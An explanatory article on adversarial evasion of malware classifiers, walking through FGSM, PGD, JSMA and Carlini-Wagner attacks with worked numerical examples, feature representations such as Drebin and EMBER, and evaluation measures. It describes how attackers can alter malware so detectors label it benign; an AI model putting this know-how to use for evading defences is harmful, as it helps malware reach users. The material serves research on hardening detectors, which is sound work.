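# Gradient-based evasion of malware classifiers (FGSM and PGD), and how far adversarial training restores detection

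## How a malware classifier works and how evasion is measured

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a file as malicious or benign. Antivirus products run such models alongside signatures, which are hand-written rules that match malware already known to analysts. A trained model can also catch files that no analyst has seen, because it relies on patterns that many malicious files share. An attacker who knows or guesses those patterns may be able to alter a malicious file just enough that the classifier labels it benign. Researchers call this an evasion attack when it happens at test time, after the classifier has been trained. A sample deliberately changed to make a classifier err is called an adversarial example.

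The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two standard ways of finding such changes. Both use the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which its error grows fastest. FGSM takes one step that moves every feature by a fixed amount. PGD takes many small steps and returns after each one to the set of changes the attacker may make. Researchers most often counter them with adversarial training, in which the developer generates new adversarial examples against the current model at each training step and trains the model to label them correctly. How much detection this restores depends on the attack, the classifier's input type and, to a surprising degree, the measure a study reports.

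### From a file to a verdict

Static detection analyses a file without running it, while dynamic detection runs the file in an isolated environment and records its behaviour. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, avoid dynamic analysis because it needs a specially instrumented virtual machine, and because some malware detects that environment and behaves differently inside it. Static detection is also limited, since no procedure can classify every possible program correctly. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, acknowledge this but still consider static detection an important layer of protection because, when it works, it identifies malware before the file runs.

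A static classifier starts with feature extraction, which turns the file into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The model computes a score from that vector and classifies the file as malware if the score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.871, the baseline model that Anderson and Roth released with their dataset caught about 93% of the malware in the test set while flagging fewer than 0.1% of the benign files. At that setting, a file that scores 0.90 is classified as malware and one that scores 0.85 is not. A lower threshold would catch more malware but raise more false alarms.

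### Four ways to turn a file into numbers

The simplest representation is a vector of yes-or-no indicators. A Windows program declares which operating system functions it imports, and a classifier can use one position in the vector for each function. For example, the first position could stand for GetTickCount, which reads the time since the system started, and the second for CreateFileMappingA, which maps a file into memory. A program that imports only GetTickCount then becomes (1, 0).

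Drebin, a detector for Android apps (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), applies the same idea on a large scale. It collects eight sets of text strings from each app's manifest and code, including requested permissions, suspicious API calls (calls to functions of the Android system) and network addresses. The data contained roughly 545,000 different strings, so each app became a vector of that many zeros and ones, nearly all of them zeros. An app that sends text messages to premium numbers would have a 1 for the permission SEND_SMS and a 1 for telephony hardware, and perhaps a 0 for the permission to delete packages. The model is linear, which means it adds up the weights of the features present and compares the sum with a threshold. In FakeInstaller, a family of malware that hides inside repackaged popular apps, the call sendSMS contributed 1.12 to the score on average and the SEND_SMS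 permission 0.84. Drebin detected 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 1% of benign apps.

*Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) extracted these features from newer apps and found that models built on them were still competitive, though weaker than models built on API calls. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) describes the features as widely adopted.

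A second representation summarises the file in counts and measurements. Anderson and Roth's EMBER dataset describes 1.1 million Windows files this way. One of its sample records describes a file of 33,334 bytes with 41 imported functions and 170 printable strings that average about eight characters. Other entries give the frequency of each of the 256 possible byte values and the entropy of each section, a measure of how unpredictable its bytes are. To compress the list of imports, EMBER uses a fixed hash function that assigns each imported function to one of 1,024 slots, so different functions can share a slot. The full vector has 2,351 entries. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) updated the format to 2,568 entries and applied it to more than 3.2 million files of six types. The older version is still in use, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026)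 targets a classifier trained on the 2018 data.

The third approach drops hand-made features and gives a neural network the raw bytes. MalConv, the network of Raff and colleagues, takes sequences of about two million bytes. Windows executables begin with the letters MZ, so the first two numbers in the sequence are 77 and 90. Byte 77 is no closer in meaning to byte 78 than to byte 200, so MalConv uses a learned table, called an embedding, to replace each byte with a vector. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) gives the vector's length as eight. The network then applies 128 filters to successive windows of 500 bytes and keeps only each filter's strongest response across the file. This suits executables, because their parts can appear in almost any order. The output is a probability, and a file counts as malware at 0.5 or above.

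Classifiers that read raw bytes require much less feature design, but they were no more accurate in early comparisons. When Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files used to build EMBER, it detected 92.2% of malware at a false positive rate below 0.1%, slightly less than their untuned baseline model, which used summary features. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes how research on byte sequences has since moved from convolutional networks like MalConv to transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

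A classifier can also treat a file's bytes as the pixels of an image. The simplest version in *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) fills a 224 by 224 greyscale image row by row with the file's first 50,176 bytes, where 0 is black and 255 is white. The MZ at the start becomes two fairly dark pixels in the top left corner. The method truncates longer files and pads shorter ones with zeros. *CNN vs ELM for Image-Based Malware Classification* (2021) describes another convention, in which the image width depends on the file size, from 32 pixels for files under 10 kB to 1,024 for files over 1,000 kB. *Malware Images* reports 98% accuracy for sorting 9,458 malware samples into 25 families, which is a different task from distinguishing malware from benign software.

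### The loss and its gradient

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a classifier is about a sample whose true label is known. For a malicious file with a predicted malware probability of *p*, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of *p*. It is about 0.05 when the model is 95% sure of the right answer and about 2.3 when it gives the right answer only a 10% chance. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to bring the loss down over many samples. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes the input *x* to push the loss up. The gradient with respect to the input shows how:

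∇ₓL(θ, x, y) = (∂L/∂x₁, ∂L/∂x₂, …, ∂L/∂xₙ)

Here *y* is the true label and *n* is the number of features. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when one feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For a malicious sample, raising a feature with a positive entry or lowering one with a negative entry makes the file look more benign. In a neural network, a single backward pass computes all *n* entries, so the attacker does not need to try the features one by one.

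Drebin's linear model is the easiest case because the gradient of its score is its list of weights, which is the same for every app. A feature with a large negative weight moves any app that has it towards the benign side. MalConv uses a table to convert each byte into an embedding vector, and this lookup is not differentiable, so the gradient can be computed for the vectors but not for the bytes. An attacker can learn which direction to move an embedding vector in, but must still find a byte whose vector lies in roughly that direction.

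Gradient-boosted decision trees, the model type behind the EMBER baseline, have no gradient that an attacker can use directly. A decision tree is a chain of tests such as "is the file larger than 40,000 bytes?", and every path through the tests ends in a leaf with a fixed value. The baseline adds up the values from 100 trees with 31 leaves each. If the 33,334-byte file grows by one byte, it normally lands in the same leaves and its score stays the same. The score is therefore flat almost everywhere and jumps at the cut-off points, so its gradient is zero or undefined. (The "gradient" in the name refers to how training builds the trees.) An attacker can still evade the trees by training a substitute, a neural network that imitates the tree model, and computing gradients on that; *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes that adversarial malware made on one model can evade another. The attacker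 can also query the tree model repeatedly and keep the changes that lower its score.

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

An attacker computes gradients in feature space, the space of the numbers that the classifier receives, but needs a malware file in problem space, the space of real files. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the step from a file to its feature vector as a function φ. For software this function usually has no inverse, because many files share one vector and some vectors match no file. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) adds that the function is usually not differentiable either, which makes it hard to carry a gradient back through it to the file. After finding a change to an EMBER vector that evades the classifier, the attacker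 still has to produce a file that has the new vector, runs and does what the original did. With raw bytes the two spaces nearly coincide, but an arbitrary change to a byte of machine code can still break the program.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the room for change. Pierazzi and colleagues break it down into the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters:

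- In a white-box attack the attacker knows all four and can compute the exact gradient wherever one exists.
- In a grey-box attack the attacker knows some of them. A typical case is an attacker who knows the feature set and the algorithm, collects similar training data and trains a substitute.
- In a black-box attack the attacker can only query the model or guess at it, with perhaps a general idea of the features, for instance that they come from static analysis.

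FGSM and PGD in their original form are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker needs the model's parameters. Few criminals will have those for a commercial antivirus model, so a white-box test overstates what most attackers can do today. It is still the more informative test of a defence, because parameters can leak and substitute models can come close to the original. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that an attacker with full knowledge of a hardened model also knows how its developer hardened it.

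### Counting evasions

Two of the most common measures of an attack's outcome are easy to confuse. The evasion rate is the share of all malware samples that the classifier labels benign under attack, including those it would have missed without the attack. The attack success rate is the share of initially detected malware samples that the classifier labels benign under attack.

For example, a classifier might miss 80 of the 1,000 malware samples in a test set before any attack. An attacker then alters the other 920, and 460 of them pass as benign.

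| Measure | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malware labelled benign | 80 | 80 + 460 = 540 |
| Evasion rate | 80 / 1,000 = 8% | 540 / 1,000 = 54% |
| Attack success rate | – | 460 / 920 = 50% |

The four-point gap between the two rates widens as the classifier gets worse on unaltered files, which adversarial training can cause. Suppose a hardened version of the model misses 150 samples without any attack, and the attack now succeeds on 340 of the remaining 850. The attack success rate drops ten points, from 50% to 40%, but the evasion rate drops only five, from 54% to 49%, because the hardened model misses 70 more unaltered samples.

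Robust accuracy is the share of attacked samples that the classifier still labels correctly. In the first example, it is 46% if the 80 samples missed before the attack are counted and 50% if they are not. Some evaluations also include unattacked benign files. Adding 1,000 of these, with 990 labelled correctly, raises the result for the same classifier and attack to (460 + 990) / 2,000, or 72.5%. Interpreting a robust accuracy figure therefore requires knowing which files were counted.

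All of these figures also depend on the threshold. A classifier that called every file malicious would have an evasion rate of zero but be useless. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting detection at a fixed false positive rate. They set the threshold so that, say, 1% of benign files trigger an alarm, then count how much malware the classifier catches. To compare models before and after adversarial training, they need to set the threshold separately for each one, since training also shifts the scores of benign files. The tolerable rate depends on the setting. Arp and colleagues considered 1% acceptable for phones, whose owners in the United States had an average of 41 apps installed in 2012. At that rate, a scanner that checks 100,000 benign files on a company's computers would raise 1,000 false alarms, and Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks require rates below 0.1%.

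Clean performance, meaning performance on unaltered files, depends on which malware the test contains. Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, which is why they call their dataset relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues assembled a harder "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had at first missed. Their general classifier had caught 94.48% of ordinary test malware at a 1% false positive rate. On a combined measure of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and detection, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 on the challenge files. Part of that drop arises because the challenge test has about 48 benign files for every malicious one, while the ordinary test has equal numbers. Even so, the classifier clearly did poorly on these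 files, although none had been made using its gradients.

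## FGSM and PGD: one gradient step and many

An attacker who has the gradient must still decide how far to move each feature while staying within the perturbation set, which is every modified version of the sample the attacker may produce. FGSM calculates the gradient once and takes one step, while PGD recalculates it after each of many small steps, which helps when the best direction changes along the way.

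### Deriving FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM for image classifiers. Their attacker has a budget ε (epsilon) and may raise or lower every feature by at most that amount. Let δ be the change to the sample and *g* the gradient of the loss. For a small change, the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

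The attacker cannot affect L(x), so the task is to make the remaining sum as large as possible. Each feature has its own term and its own allowance, which means the attacker can choose each δ separately. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the first gradient entry is 3. The best choice for that feature is +0.1, which adds 0.3 to the loss. If the second entry is −0.02, the best choice is −0.1, which adds 0.002. The second feature barely matters, but moving it less would save nothing, because its unused allowance cannot go to the first feature. Every feature should therefore move by the full ε, and only the sign of its gradient entry matters:

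x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Under a linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries.

A linear model's score is a sum over its features, so tiny changes to many features can add up to a large effect. With *n* features and an average weight size of *m*, FGSM shifts the score by εmn. If ε is 0.05 and *m* is 0.01, the shift is 0.005 for ten features and 5 for ten thousand. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that their expected effect is zero. In one of their tests, a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered images. FGSM raised it to 99% with an ε of 0.25, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

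### A classifier with four features

A logistic classifier with four features is small enough to show the whole calculation. Its weights are (2, 1.5, −1.5, −2) and its bias is −1. The first two features suggest malware, and the last two suggest benign software. The classifier adds the weighted features and the bias to get a score *s*, then converts the score into a malware probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). It flags any file with a score of at least 0, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.5.

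A malware sample that has only the first two features is the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). Its score is 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5 and its probability is 0.924, so the classifier detects it.

For a malicious sample, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the weights, which here gives (−0.152, −0.114, 0.114, 0.152). The signs are minus, minus, plus, plus. With ε at 0.5, FGSM lowers the first two features by 0.5 and raises the last two by 0.5, and the sample becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The new score is:

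1 + 0.75 − 0.75 − 1 − 1 = −1

The malware probability is now 0.269, so the sample evades the classifier. The score fell by 3.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.5 × 7). The attack succeeds only if ε exceeds 2.5 / 7, or about 0.357. With ε at 0.3, the score would fall only to 0.4 and the classifier would still detect the sample.

If these features are binary, no real file can have a value of 0.5 for any of them, so the attacker would still have to round each value to 0 or 1.

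### How straight is a neural network?

For a logistic classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget exactly. For a neural network, it relies on the straight-line approximation, and researchers disagree about how accurate that is. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, partly because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

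There is evidence for and against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the network's internal score for the attacker's chosen label changed almost linearly along the straight path from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the same kind of path in finer detail. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend at the borders between them. The path from an original image to its FGSM version crossed many of these borders, more than a path in a random direction did. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation.

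These findings can both be true, since a line with many slight bends may still look straight overall. But some bends are sharp enough to reverse the effect of a step, and FGSM cannot account for them because it computes the gradient only at the starting point.

### PGD step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described an attack as a search for the point in the perturbation set where the loss is highest. Their main tool for this search was PGD, whose basic update is:

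xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here *t* counts the steps and α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the perturbation set with the nearest point inside it. The full procedure is:

1. Start at the original sample or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a step of size α that raises the loss.
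3. Project the result back into the perturbation set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Keep the visited point with the highest loss.

FGSM is the special case of PGD that takes one step of size ε from the original sample. PGD is called projected gradient "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is equivalent to descending its negative.

The update formula does not include the fifth step, and some implementations return the last point. Two of the attacks on yes-or-no features in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) include it by choosing the highest-loss vector among all those visited.

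Using the sign also keeps the step size from shrinking with the gradient. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), who adapted PGD to malware features in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, pointed out that the gradient shrinks towards zero when the classifier is very confident. In the four-feature classifier, with α at 0.1, a step along the raw gradient would move the first feature by only 0.015, while a sign step moves it by 0.1. At a malware probability of 0.9999, the raw step would be about 0.00002.

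### Why PGD gains nothing on a linear model

Running PGD on the four-feature classifier with steps of 0.1 and the same budget of 0.5 gives these scores:

2.5 → 1.8 → 1.1 → 0.4 → −0.3 → −1

After five steps, each needing one gradient, PGD reaches (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the same point FGSM reached with a single gradient. A sixth step would push every feature past its limit, and the projection would bring the sample back to this point. The gradient gets larger as the classifier becomes less confident, but it is always a negative multiple of the same weights, so its signs never change.

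### A case where PGD wins

PGD has an advantage when the best direction changes within the budget. Consider a classifier with a single feature *t* and this score:

score(t) = 1 − 4·max(t, 0) + 6·max(t − 0.3, 0)

The function max(z, 0), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), is a standard building block of neural networks. The score stays at 1 while *t* is below 0, falls with a slope of −4 until *t* reaches 0.3, and then rises with a slope of 2. The classifier again flags a file at a score of 0 or more, so a file evades it only when *t* is between 0.25 and 0.4.

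The malware sample starts at *t* = 0.1 with a score of 0.6, and the budget is 0.5. At that point the score falls as *t* grows, so both attacks increase *t*:

| Attack | t | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.6 | malware |
| FGSM, one step of 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | malware |
| PGD, first step of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | malware |
| PGD, second step of 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | benign |

FGSM jumps over the whole evading range, while PGD lands in it on the second step.

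PGD should keep the best point it has found, because a later step can undo the evasion. At the bend, software commonly uses the slope on the left, which is still −4, so the third step moves to 0.4. There the score is exactly 0 and the classifier flags the sample again. The slope at 0.4 is positive, so the fourth step returns to 0.3 and the fifth goes back to 0.4. A five-step attack that returned only its last point would report a failure, even though it had found an evading sample twice.

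The example also shows how FGSM can make a classifier look safer than it is. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM would land on 0.3 and evade detection, but with a budget of 0.5 it fails, even though the larger perturbation set contains every point in the smaller one. If an attack succeeds less often as its budget grows, it is missing evasions that exist, so the result is not evidence of robustness.

### Random starts and restarts

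PGD can also get stuck. In the one-feature example, the budget allows any *t* from −0.4 to 0.6. Below 0 the score is flat, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. A sample that started on a flat stretch would appear robust even if there were evading points nearby.

A random start can help the attack avoid this. If the attacker picks a starting value uniformly between −0.4 and 0.6, it falls on the flat stretch 40% of the time. From any value above 0, steps of 0.1 reach the evading range and can't skip over it, because it is 0.15 wide. With five independent random starts, the chance that all of them fail is about 1% (0.4⁵). The attacker then keeps the best result.

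Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of steps and restarts on a network for recognising handwritten digits, which they had already hardened against PGD. The budget was 0.3 per pixel and the step size 0.01. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Accuracy of the hardened network |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
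| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The strongest version of PGD took 2,000 gradient steps per image and produced an error rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.4% for FGSM. On a hardened network for small colour photographs, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. PGD caused more errors than FGSM on both networks, by up to 6.3 percentage points on the first and 10.3 on the second.

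Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many widely separated points with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist. Their evidence came from images with a limit on the change to each pixel, so it may not carry over to malware features with different limits.

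FGSM is nearly as strong as PGD when the budget is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear within it. For larger budgets, Mądry and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone. They cite an earlier evaluation that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 per pixel. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that accurate against the best attack.

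### Three ways to limit the change

The limit on each individual feature is only one way to define a budget. Carlini and Wagner list three common measures of distance. The ℓ∞ (l-infinity) distance is the largest change to any one feature, ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change, and ℓ0 is the number of features that differ. PGD works with all three, but the best step and the projection are different for each:

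| Limit | Best step on a straight-line loss | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ at most ε | Move every feature by ε, following the gradient's signs | Clip each feature's change to between −ε and ε |
| ℓ2 at most ε | Move along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε | Shrink the whole change in proportion until its length is ε |
| ℓ0 at most *k* | Move the *k* features with the most to gain as far as their range allows | Keep the *k* largest changes and undo the rest |

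Suppose a step has changed two features by 0.6 and 0.8, so the change has an ℓ2 length of 1. Projecting it onto an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 gives (0.3, 0.4). An ℓ0 limit of one feature gives (0, 0.8). The attacker must also keep every feature within its valid range, such as 0 to 1.

The ℓ2 step uses the size of each gradient entry because the features share one budget, so changing one feature more leaves less for the others. The same budget value is therefore much stricter under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best attack on the four-feature classifier lowers the score only to 0.73, so the sample is still flagged as malware. FGSM's change to that sample had an ℓ2 length of 1. With ten thousand features, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of 50.

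The ℓ0 limit is harder to combine with gradients. Carlini and Wagner note that the number of changed features has no useful derivative. Small projected steps also tend to get stuck, because the projection keeps only the *k* largest changes and resets every other feature to its original value. The reset features must then build up their changes from zero, while the features chosen early keep theirs.

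### Which limit suits which malware representation

The ℓ∞ limit suits photographs because a person is unlikely to notice a slight change to every pixel. Nobody looks at a malware feature vector, so a limit has to reflect what the attacker can change without breaking the file.

For yes-or-no features, such as Drebin's permissions and API calls, counting the changed features makes the most sense as a measure of distance. An ℓ∞ budget below 0.5 has no effect, because rounding to the nearest whole value restores the original vector. A budget of 0.5 or more lets every file, malicious or benign, reach the same vector of halves that evaded the four-feature classifier, the equivalent of the uniform grey image. Instead of a distance, Al-Dujaili and colleagues used the rule that the attacker may add any number of features but may not remove any, since removing one could break the malware. Under this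 rule, a sample with two absent features has four allowed versions including the original, and one with 100 absent features has 2¹⁰⁰.

Summary features such as EMBER's mix different units. A change of 0.5 is negligible for a file size in bytes but large for an entropy, which ranges from 0 to 8. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit is therefore meaningful only after the developer scales the features to comparable ranges. Even then, the features may not change independently. In an example from Li and colleagues, features record short sequences of API calls, so inserting one call changes several features at once.

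For raw bytes, the natural budget is the number of bytes altered, again an ℓ0 limit, because byte values are codes with no meaningful order. Moving every byte by at most one is therefore not a small change to a program. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* used gradients to evade MalConv with few changes to each file. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit makes sense for MalConv's embedding vectors, but not for the bytes they represent. The same problem affects classifiers that read a file as an image, since an ℓ∞ attack on the pixels may be barely visible in the picture yet alter nearly every byte of the program.

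### Attacks that look for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the perturbation budget, then raise the loss as far as they can within it. Two other well-known gradient attacks instead look for the smallest change that produces the wrong label.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), tries to change as few features as possible. It computes how each feature affects the classifier's outputs, changes the features that most help the attacker, and repeats until the label flips or the change reaches a preset maximum. The attack succeeded on 97% of handwritten digits while changing 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. This greedy search never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it does not always find the smallest possible set of changes.

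Against the four-feature classifier, a JSMA-style attack would begin with the first or fourth feature, which have the largest weights. Fully changing either one lowers the score to 0.5, which is not enough to evade detection. Changing both lowers it to −1.5, so the attack stops after two features.

In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019) chose JSMA to attack a McAfee malware detector because they wanted to alter few features. The detector used 491 features based on how often a program called particular Windows functions, scaled to between 0 and 1. The attack could only increase these values. After it raised 12 of them by 0.1 each, the detector caught 9.9% of 28,874 malware samples. Increasing randomly chosen features did not reduce detection, so the drop came from JSMA's choice of features.

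Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to evade:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

*D* is the distance, and *f* is a function that drops to 0 or below only when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The constant *c* balances the two. If *c* is too small, the attack makes a change too small to evade the classifier, and if it is too large, the change may be bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest *c* that works.

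For the four-feature classifier, *D* can be the squared ℓ2 length of the change, and *f* can be the score when it is positive and zero otherwise. With *c* = 0.2, the best solution still scores 1.25 and fails to evade. For *c* = 0.4 and above, the solution is (0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.4), which lies on the boundary between malware and benign, so a slight further move in the same direction would evade detection. This change has an ℓ2 length of about 0.71. FGSM's change is longer, at 1, but takes the score past the boundary to −1.

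FGSM and PGD give an evasion rate for a chosen budget, while JSMA and Carlini-Wagner give the size of the change that each sample needed to evade detection. A developer who knows that attackers can add at most 20 features needs the evasion rate for that budget. The size of the change is more useful when nobody knows the attacker's real limit.

Finding a near-minimal change takes far more computation than FGSM's single gradient step. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack, they tried 20 values of *c* for each image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value, although most of the improvement came within the first 1,000. Goodfellow and colleagues saw FGSM's speed as one of its main benefits, because earlier attacks had been too slow to supply adversarial examples for training.

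## Gradient attacks when features are only present or absent

FGSM and PGD can set a feature to 0.5, but a feature that only records whether something is present must be 0 or 1. An attacker can still use gradients by relaxing the problem, which means letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1 during the search and converting it to 0 or 1 afterwards. The conversion can undo the attack, and the gradient can point the search in the wrong direction before then.

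### Half a feature

The one-feature classifier that PGD evaded earlier shows how a gradient can mislead an attacker. Its score is 1 − 4·max(t, 0) + 6·max(t − 0.3, 0), and a sample evades it only when *t* is between 0.25 and 0.4. If the feature can only be absent (*t* = 0) or present (*t* = 1), no file lies in that range. A file scores 1 without the feature and 1.2 with it, so adding the feature makes the file look slightly more malicious. But the slope just above 0 is −4, so an attacker who follows the gradient will add the feature. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) warns that an attacker can compute gradients on a relaxed version of the problem, but they may be wrong for the discrete version.

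The four-feature classifier is linear, so the gradient always has the right signs and only the rounding can go wrong. With ε at 0.5, FGSM turned the malware sample (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which scored −1 and evaded detection. If the attacker then rounds values above 0.5 up to 1 and all others down to 0, and restores the two features the malware started with, the result is the original sample (1, 1, 0, 0), which scores 2.5.

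With ε at 0.6, FGSM produces (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6). The last two features round up to 1 and the first two are restored to their original value of 1, giving (1, 1, 1, 1). This sample's score is −1, so it evades the classifier.

Rounding conventions differ for a value of exactly 0.5. Al-Dujaili and colleagues round up only values above 0.5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) describes a rule that also rounds up 0.5, and under that rule the smaller budget would have been enough.

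### Why attackers may add but not remove

Many studies allow an attack only to add features, because removing one could break the malware. This is why the original features are put back. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) followed this rule when attacking neural networks that used Drebin features. They also limited the number of additions and confined them to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Up to 85% of the malicious apps still passed as benign. *REPLICANT* (2026) notes that adding a feature also takes work, because the attacker has to introduce the corresponding code.

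Researchers sometimes forbid attackers from removing features because they cannot check the effect on the program. Verwer and colleagues describe a competition in which teams attacked and defended malware classifiers using only feature vectors. Without the source code, nobody could tell whether removing a function call would damage a program, so the organisers allowed only changes from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

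Al-Dujaili and colleagues write the rule as a perturbation set. For a sample *x* with *m* features, it is:

S(x) = { x̄ ∈ {0, 1}ᵐ : x̄ⱼ = 1 wherever xⱼ = 1 }

The set contains every vector that keeps all the features of *x*, so its size is 2 to the power of the number of absent features. The sample in the four-feature classifier has four versions:

| Version | Features added | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
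| (1, 1, 0, 0) | none | 2.5 | malware |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | third | 1 | malware |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | fourth | 0.5 | malware |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | third and fourth | −1 | benign |

An attacker can evade this classifier by adding two features, but not by adding only one. S(x) doesn't limit how many features an attacker may add, so a study that uses it without a budget tests the classifier against the strongest attacker the add-only rule permits.

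A real classifier has too many features for anyone to check every version of a program. The Windows files that Al-Dujaili and colleagues collected used 22,761 different API calls, each with its own position in the vector. A program that imports 100 of them has 22,661 absent features, and the number of versions in its S(x) has more than 6,800 digits. Even an attacker limited to ten additions would have about 10³⁷ combinations to try.

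S(x) only approximates what an attacker can do to a file. It treats the features as independent, but Li and colleagues point out that Drebin's entries for used permissions depend on the permissions an app requests and the restricted calls it makes, so they ruled out changing those entries directly. S(x) may be too strict in other respects, since Li and colleagues consider some removals possible, for instance when an attacker renames a component. *StratDef* (2022), however, rules out removing any feature that comes from the manifest. Two studies of the same Drebin features can therefore test attackers with different capabilities.

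### Four attacks that end on whole values

Al-Dujaili and colleagues devised four ways to search S(x) with gradients. Two run FGSM for *k* small steps and round at the end, which makes them forms of PGD. The other two change whole features at every step.

**FGSM with deterministic rounding (dFGSM).** At each step the attack moves every feature by α in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

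xⱼᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xⱼᵗ + α · sign(∂L/∂xⱼᵗ), 0, 1 )

After *k* steps, it sets feature *j* to 1 if its value is above a fixed threshold or if the original sample had the feature, and to 0 otherwise. It then keeps the rounded vector or the original, whichever has the higher loss. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 50 steps of 0.02, which add up to 1, so a feature can move from 0 to 1 if its gradient keeps the same sign. If the steps added up to less than the threshold, rounding would cancel every addition, as it did in the example with ε at 0.5.

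The clipping range lets the malware's own features drift towards 0 during the search, although the attack restores them at the end. The attack can therefore compute later gradients on a sample that lacks features the final one will have. This does no harm on a linear model, but on a neural network it can make the attack add the wrong features.

**FGSM with randomised rounding (rFGSM).** The steps are the same, but each feature gets its own threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.6 has a 60% chance of becoming 1. In the four-feature example, the attack that stopped at 0.5 now has a one in four chance of adding both absent features and evading. An attacker who rounded the same vector five times would have about a 76% chance of evading at least once.

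**Bit gradient ascent (BGA).** This attack never leaves the whole values. At each step it flips every feature for which

(1 − 2xⱼᵗ) · ∂L/∂xⱼᵗ ≥ ‖∇L‖₂ / √m

and then restores any original feature it has removed. The factor on the left is 1 for an absent feature and −1 for a present one, so the left side estimates how much flipping the feature would raise the loss. The right side is the gradient's length divided by the square root of the number of features, a kind of average size for its entries. The attack can therefore add many features in one step, and it can take an added feature out again if the gradient there has reversed.

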